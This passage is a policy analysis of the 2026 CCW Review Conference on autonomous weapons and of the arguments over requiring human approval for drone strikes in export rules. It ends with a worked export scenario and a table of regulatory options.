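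### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), the seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Their proposal specified no prohibitions and left the protocol's contents to the negotiators, who would build on the September report.

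On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed this plan early in the conference, while about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. Its main points agree with the news agencies' reports. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. Over the rest of the week, the mandate became weaker in stages:

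- By Thursday evening, delegates had put every important part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new version called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a binding protocol.
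- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NPR report that negotiators announced the deal on 21 November. The GGE will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument under humanitarian law. States will decide whether it should be binding only after the drafting is finished.

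Russia was the most open opponent. It reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia also kept observers, including the European Union, out of the formal talks. The other delegations moved much of the work into informal meetings to get around the Russian veto.

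The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold holds it as responsible for the outcome as Russia. The public evidence against the United States is weaker, since the reported objections to the last two drafts were Russian, but the final mandate gave the United States much of what it had asked for. The United States also has a growing stake in these weapons, because the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

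China's position is less clear. In September it welcomed the GGE's report, supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" next mandate, but it didn't say whether the rules should be binding. That omission is significant because one Chinese company makes most of the world's consumer drones.

European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that proposed a protocol. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain had resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel.

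A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states seeking binding rules softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

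The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the criticism suggests. Even if the GGE had been given a mandate to negotiate, the CCW would still have required consensus, so Russia or the United States could have blocked the final text. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" seems worse, because the mandate doesn't instruct the GGE to limit anything. The group could spend two years on a document that restates existing law and still fulfil its mandate.

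The new mandate also keeps the talks within humanitarian law. An agreement could still include a transfer clause, as the mines protocol does, but one party would have to propose it and every other party would have to accept it. A state that wanted a human-in-the-loop condition on exports would probably find it easier to start with a ban on supplying autonomous weapons to armed groups. Governments that want these weapons for their own armies have an interest in denying them to rebels, although states that arm rebels abroad might object.

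### Taking the issue outside the CCW

Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. The Future of Life Institute wants to take the issue to another forum, and Løvold argues that governments serious about protecting people will have to do the same. Those governments could negotiate with other willing states, as happened with the 1997 mine ban, or start talks through the UN General Assembly, where a minority can't block a vote.

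Russia and India, which want to go slowly, oppose a rival process. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, but in September it also warned against moving the talks. It feared that several forums would deepen divisions between states when they most needed a common approach.

A treaty negotiated outside the GGE could include a stronger transfer rule than any the GGE has drafted. Its members could agree to supply armed drones only to governments, and only if the drones need human approval to strike. It would not bind Chinese drone makers if China stayed out, and it would not stop anyone from arming a camera drone at home. But it could prevent companies in member states from selling or publishing targeting software that lets drones strike without human approval.

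## The arguments over a human-in-the-loop condition

After the failure in Geneva, a government that wants a human-in-the-loop condition will probably have to write it into its own export law and defend it at home. Some critics say the condition wouldn't stop anyone who wants to kill, and others say it would disarm countries under attack. Both objections have merit, but they apply to different buyers.

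### Limiting the size of an attack

Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute make the best-known case for keeping people involved. They use it to argue for a treaty, but it also applies to release:

1. If a person has to approve each strike, a bigger attack needs more people.
2. Autonomous weapons remove that need, so a few people can launch as many as they can afford.
3. With enough money, a few people could therefore kill as many as an army could.
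4. So nobody should release weapons that strike without a person's approval.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) imagines a shipping container packed with a million tiny drones, each able to kill one person. He admits this is speculative. He worries that a war with such weapons could grow smoothly from ten deaths to 100,000, without the obvious threshold that a nuclear explosion would mark.

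If each approval took 20 seconds, approving a million strikes within an hour would require 5,556 people, and few groups could recruit that many people willing to kill. At two seconds per approval, 556 people would be enough.

The Future of Life Institute thinks mass production could cut the price of such a drone to about $100. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. One commenter on a post by Bogosian, a former artillery soldier who opposes a ban, objected that a 25-cent bullet can already kill someone. Another replied that most of the cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomy saves.

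Besides approvals, an attack needs people to charge, carry and launch the drones. For a small group with cheap equipment, that work may limit an attack before approvals do. The human-in-the-loop condition matters most when the attacker can already do this work, as an army or a well-funded group might.

Russell also concedes that there is no obvious way to stop people from making a few autonomous weapons at home. He thinks a handful would be about as dangerous as the same number of piloted drones, and that either kind could raise the death toll of a single atrocity from tens to hundreds. He makes an exception for assassination, which is easier without a radio link to jam or trace.

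### The *Slaughterbots* exchange

Russell was the main person behind *Slaughterbots*, as Crowder (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, replied to the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017). He called the film great propaganda but said it failed as an argument for a ban.

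Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

He judged these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful", and pointed out that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. He also thought nobody could keep crude home-made versions from terrorists, just as governments cannot stop people from driving cars into crowds.

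Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018 that they still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They also said that the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would fail. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), Scharre concluded that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed on how people and institutions would react. According to a summary of the article under his byline, he predicted that non-state groups would launch larger and more autonomous drone attacks, but not on a scale amounting to "mass destruction".

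Events so far have fit that forecast. Scharre cited an attack by 13 drones on a Russian air base in Syria, and the 2026 attack on Gao used about 25. But eight years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the likelihood of a rare event, particularly while the necessary software is still scarce.

A later exchange, in the discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, is more useful for deciding what to export. The article sets out the Future of Life Institute's case. A critic replied that building hundreds of thousands of killer drones would take an industrial effort beyond any non-state group, and that an army was unlikely to build them and then lose them to terrorists. Even if someone did steal them, the critic argued, small drones have a short range, most people are indoors at any given time, and news of the attack would spread within minutes.

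The article's defender largely agreed about terrorist groups, but said the greater danger came from smaller states that make or buy such weapons. Manufacturers sell to states, and states lose weapons or pass them on, as Syria did to Hezbollah.

This route passes through export licensing. Scharre's confidence that governments can keep military weapons from terrorists also depends on governments controlling who gets those weapons. Someone who finds the film absurd can therefore still support a human-in-the-loop condition on exports. The condition would make a stolen shipment less useful to a thief, at least until somebody alters the software.

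### Keeping someone answerable

Campaigners also argue that somebody should answer for every killing. If nobody can fairly answer for a machine's choice, a person has to make each decision to kill. Russell reports the usual reply, that the law already covers the people who launch the attack. They are criminals if they intended an atrocity and negligent if they carelessly caused one.

Bogosian adds that soldiers rarely make the kind of moral choice that campaigners have in mind. In an artillery attack, an observer asks for fire on a position. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, then passes the firing angle to the gun crews. Nobody in the chain deliberates about whether the killing is moral. When innocent people die, the commander is often blamed for bad procedures, and Bogosian would blame an engineer or programmer on the same grounds.

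That answer works well for an army, which has records, investigators and courts. It works less well for a released product, because the programmer may be an anonymous volunteer or may work for a company abroad that told every customer to obey the law.

An approval step also doesn't identify the person who gave the approval. In his TED talk *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, the novelist Daniel Suarez (2013) warned of "anonymous war", in which investigators sift through a drone's wreckage and can't tell who sent it. He proposed that factories build a cryptographically signed identity into each drone, like a car's number plate. Investigators could learn more about the drone's owner from this identity than from an approval step, but a person who builds a drone at home can leave it out.

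Requiring human approval helps investigators indirectly, because the operator needs a link to the drone and investigators may be able to trace its radio signal. Otherwise it helps mainly if the system records who approved what. If the records are poor or the operator has too little time to decide, say two seconds, a seller could use the approval step to blame the operator for bad software.

### Keeping force out of a few hands

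Suarez's main concern was political. In the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he says expensive armour and castles kept power at the top of society in 1400. Gunpowder then made the size of an army matter more, and rulers who relied on more people had to share power with them. Since autonomous weapons need very few people, he feared they could reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy".

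The history is too simple, because absolute monarchs also had cannon and large armies. Scharre gives a narrower and more convincing version of the argument in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). Dictators sometimes fall because their security forces refuse to shoot, as happened in parts of the Eastern Bloc at the end of the Cold War. Replacing those forces with autonomous weapons would remove this check. Scharre acknowledges that soldiers don't always refuse, citing the Tiananmen Square massacre.

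A commenter on Bogosian's post described a president who loses an election but keeps the codes for a robot army. Another replied that machines able to replace a whole army would need something like general intelligence, so people could demand that they have a decent moral compass. A third pointed out that many narrow machines might together replace an army without any of them having a moral compass. Cheap drones are narrow machines, and nothing in a program that recognises trucks would stop it from carrying out an unlawful order.

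A human-in-the-loop condition would preserve some of the check that soldiers provide. But one operator who takes 20 seconds per decision can approve 180 strikes in an hour, so a dictator would need far fewer loyal people than with infantry. Operators at a screen may also find it easier to obey than soldiers facing a crowd.

The condition wouldn't bind a government that makes its own drones. A supplier that worries about repression abroad could do more by refusing to sell armed drones to governments that shoot protesters. Suarez also warned that phone and social-media data could help a regime find the organisers of a protest movement. A willing operator could then approve strikes on them one by one.

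### Whether the condition is too weak

A human-in-the-loop condition limits how many strikes a private buyer can carry out, but it doesn't stop someone who intends to kill. It wouldn't hinder a murderer with one drone, who would choose the victim anyway.

A human-in-the-loop condition may also have little effect on armies if operators approve whatever the software suggests. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that "human-in-the-loop" is becoming a meaningless phrase that manufacturers and armed forces use to reassure the public. They say it used to suggest hands-on remote control but increasingly describes a person who presses "go" with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. They would require governments and manufacturers to disclose how autonomous each weapon is.

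In an online exchange about the Future of Life Institute's campaign, a sceptic said that a country with no drug laws could sensibly start by restricting the sale of poisons and leave the harder questions about medicines for later, but doubted that anyone could write an equally simple rule for autonomous weapons. The sceptic also thought a human in the loop would change little if that person just kept pressing "confirm". The institute's side replied that a difficult rule can still be worth writing, and that experts tend to find workable ideas when they work together.

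Another participant wanted a large technical gap between legal products and banned weapons, so that buyers couldn't easily convert a legal product into a banned one. The approval version of the example drone falls far short of this, since any private buyer could turn it into an autonomous weapon with one alteration.

For private buyers, the closest equivalent of "don't sell poison" is a ban on any public release of armed drones and strike software, with or without an approval step. Sellers could tell which products the ban covered, since few programs are made to steer a drone into a target. Private buyers would lose very little, because they have almost no lawful use for these products. Governments and licensed firms could still buy them, as laboratories can still buy poisons.

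The ban would slow down some people with good reasons to share code, such as volunteers who improve guidance software for Ukraine's army, because they would need a licence and a closed channel. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think these weapons will spread worldwide whatever anyone does, so they advise governments to avoid "futile" restrictions on AI hardware and software. But they also prefer regulating explicit weapons research and military datasets to regulating general models. A rule that covers strike software and leaves ordinary autopilots and recognition models alone comes close to that advice.

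The human-in-the-loop condition seems to be the wrong rule for the public but a more plausible one for armies, which have lawful uses for armed drones and some reason to care whom they hit.

### Whether the condition is too strict

Critics also argue that in wartime the condition mainly handicaps the defender. When jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, a drone that needs human approval can't strike, but an aggressor that ignores the rule can keep using its drones.

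Ukraine is the obvious example. In Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes and calls for an "Army of Robots". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes the dilemma as balancing survival, autonomy and ethics. A country that fears losing a war will naturally give survival the most weight.

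Fedorov's figure shows how much Ukraine depends on drones in general, not on drones that choose their own targets. People still pick the target in most strikes, and terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable already get around much of the jamming. The condition would prevent Ukraine from carrying out strikes where neither method works, mainly those on moving targets that a drone has to find after it loses contact with its operator.

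Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group has put one operator in charge of a whole raid to save manpower. There is still a human in the loop if the operator approves every strike, which is manageable with five bombers that don't all arrive at once.

Critics are right that aggressors ignore the rule. Russia's drone in Zaporizhzhia ran on a minicomputer that isn't sold in Russia but is available through resale markets, according to Ruberry. No Western export condition would have made the people who launched it wait for approval. But such a condition also doesn't stop Ukraine from making its own autonomous drones. It would most hurt a country that faces a stronger neighbour and has to import its drones.

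In the discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, the article's defender said states can hardly negotiate a ban on something they aren't willing to stop doing. The critic replied that some weapons are bad enough for a country to give up unilaterally, but that it should give up others only if its rivals do. Both points seem right for exports. A supplier could apply the human-in-the-loop condition to most customers now and make exceptions for an ally under invasion, though each exception would make it harder to ask other suppliers for restraint.

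Some opponents of the condition also think that machines could spare more civilians than people do. Bogosian notes that infantry often fire at enemy positions to keep soldiers' heads down rather than aiming at individuals, and that they memorise their rules of engagement much as a program stores an algorithm. A frightened soldier may apply those rules badly. According to Russell, American and British delegates have argued at the UN that automatic target identification can reduce the risk to civilians by being faster and more precise. Scharre adds that people who kill in war often suffer trauma and ruined family lives afterwards.

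Russell replies that this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones today. If more parties use them, more often and in less clear-cut settings, total civilian deaths could rise even if each strike is more accurate. For example, a weapon that halves civilian deaths per strike still kills more civilians if its owners strike three times as often.

Scharre describes a similar worry about landmines, which many armies scattered from the air without keeping the records that lawful use required. An autonomous drone that is safe when used carefully might similarly be used carelessly.

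Accuracy is a good reason to exempt a particular weapon after tests in the conditions where an army will use it, but not to release one to buyers who will never run those tests. If a buyer means to kill civilians, greater accuracy makes the harm worse.

### Restricting something else

Even a perfect approval step would not remove some of the dangers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that robotic armies will make wars more frequent, because leaders can start one without risking many of their own soldiers. Having a distant operator approve each strike doesn't restore that risk. Bogosian, who opposes a ban, likewise notes that remotely controlled vehicles would have the same effect as autonomous ones. In his rough model, robots increase total deaths only if governments value the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines at more than a third of the total cost of war. He thinks deaths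 could rise or fall.

**Limits on targets.** A supplier could forbid autonomous attacks on people and allow them only against objects such as tanks and radars, much as the Red Cross proposes. With some buyers, this would protect civilians better than requiring a human to approve each attack, because an operator who wants to attack a crowd can approve the strike but would have little use for a drone whose software recognises only tanks. However, the limit works only if nobody removes or replaces the recognition model, and it doesn't work for military trucks, which look too much like civilian ones.

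**A minimum size.** In late 2019 a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons met at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Russell, they discussed banning autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a rule could eliminate swarms of tiny anti-personnel drones while letting the major powers keep autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing, but fears that manufacturers would constantly push to make smaller weapons and that a black market would develop. The ban might not cover ordinary strike drones, since a drone that can destroy a truck could easily exceed the minimum.

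**Parts and explosives.** Russell compares drone controls to American rules on how much uranium a person may buy, and to international checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. Quantity limits suit concerns about mass attacks because a hobbyist needs four motors for a quadcopter, while someone building 1,000 needs 4,000. The limits would also hamper groups that fly their drones by hand. But a patient buyer can split orders between shops, and parts can be resold, as the minicomputer was to Russia. Controls on explosives would be more effective in Europe than in Mali.

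**Defences.** The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets*, a study of what the war in Ukraine means for drone terrorism, recommends jamming, physical barriers and shooting drones down. These help against every attacker, including one who has never bought a regulated product, but they are too expensive to use everywhere. A government can put nets over a power station but not over every street. Jamming is least effective against drones that don't need a radio link, so a human-in-the-loop condition would make it more useful, at least against drones without cable or terminal guidance.

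### Exporting a drone and publishing its frame

Suppose a firm wants to sell 10,000 cheap strike drones to an ally whose radio links are jammed by a stronger neighbour. The firm also wants to publish the files for the printed airframe, so that the ally's soldiers can replace broken drone arms near the front and engineers elsewhere can improve the design. It can supply either an autonomous version or one that requires human approval to strike and has terminal guidance.

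The government has several options, and could combine some of them:

| Option | What it permits | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export licence only | Either version, and publication if no other rule forbids it | Sales to buyers the government distrusts | Thieves or later owners may get drones that need no pilot |
| Human-in-the-loop condition | The approval version, and publication | Sale of drones that strike without approval | The ally needs more operators and loses some strikes beyond its links |
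| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | The approval version, an autonomous version for tanks and radars, and publication | Sale of software that hunts people | The ally can't use autonomy against infantry, and somebody has to test the software |
| Minimum size for autonomous weapons | Either version if the drone is big enough, and publication | Sale of tiny autonomous drones | Little for the ally, but also little protection from this drone |
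| No public release | Either version for the ally, with the files sent privately | Downloads from the firm's website | Outside engineers lose the design |
| Controls on parts and explosives | Either version, and publication | Some bulk purchases by unlicensed buyers | Paperwork for honest shops, and delays for hobbyists |
| Spending on defences | Either version, and publication | Some attacks, whoever made the drone | A large public bill, and many places without protection |
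| Refusal of the whole request | Neither the sale nor publication | Any contribution by this firm | The ally buys elsewhere or fights with fewer drones |

How much the condition would limit the ally depends on what the ally wants to hit. If pilots can choose seven targets in ten before they lose the link, 7,000 of the drones can still do what they were meant to do. The ally could use the other 3,000 on closer targets, but it would lose the chance to hit moving vehicles far behind the front, which could matter a great deal if those vehicles carry the neighbour's ammunition.

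If thieves took 200 autonomous drones from one of the ally's depots, they would need only enough people to launch them. If a person had to approve each strike, ten people could still approve all 200 in less than seven minutes, at 20 seconds each. The condition would make the theft less dangerous, but guarding the depot would reduce the danger more.

Allowing the sale of the version that requires human approval seems reasonable, with sealed records of each strike and a promise from the ally not to resell the drones. If the ally can show that it needs to attack tanks beyond the range of its communication links, the government could license a smaller batch of autonomous drones that recognise only tanks, for use in areas that civilians have left. The government would have to test these drones first and accept that the ally might later change their software.

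The condition doesn't help with the frame files. Publishing them would probably add little danger, but the ally doesn't need them to be public. The firm could send them privately and let a few outside engineers review them under contract. The government can stop the next shipment if the ally misuses the first drones, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.
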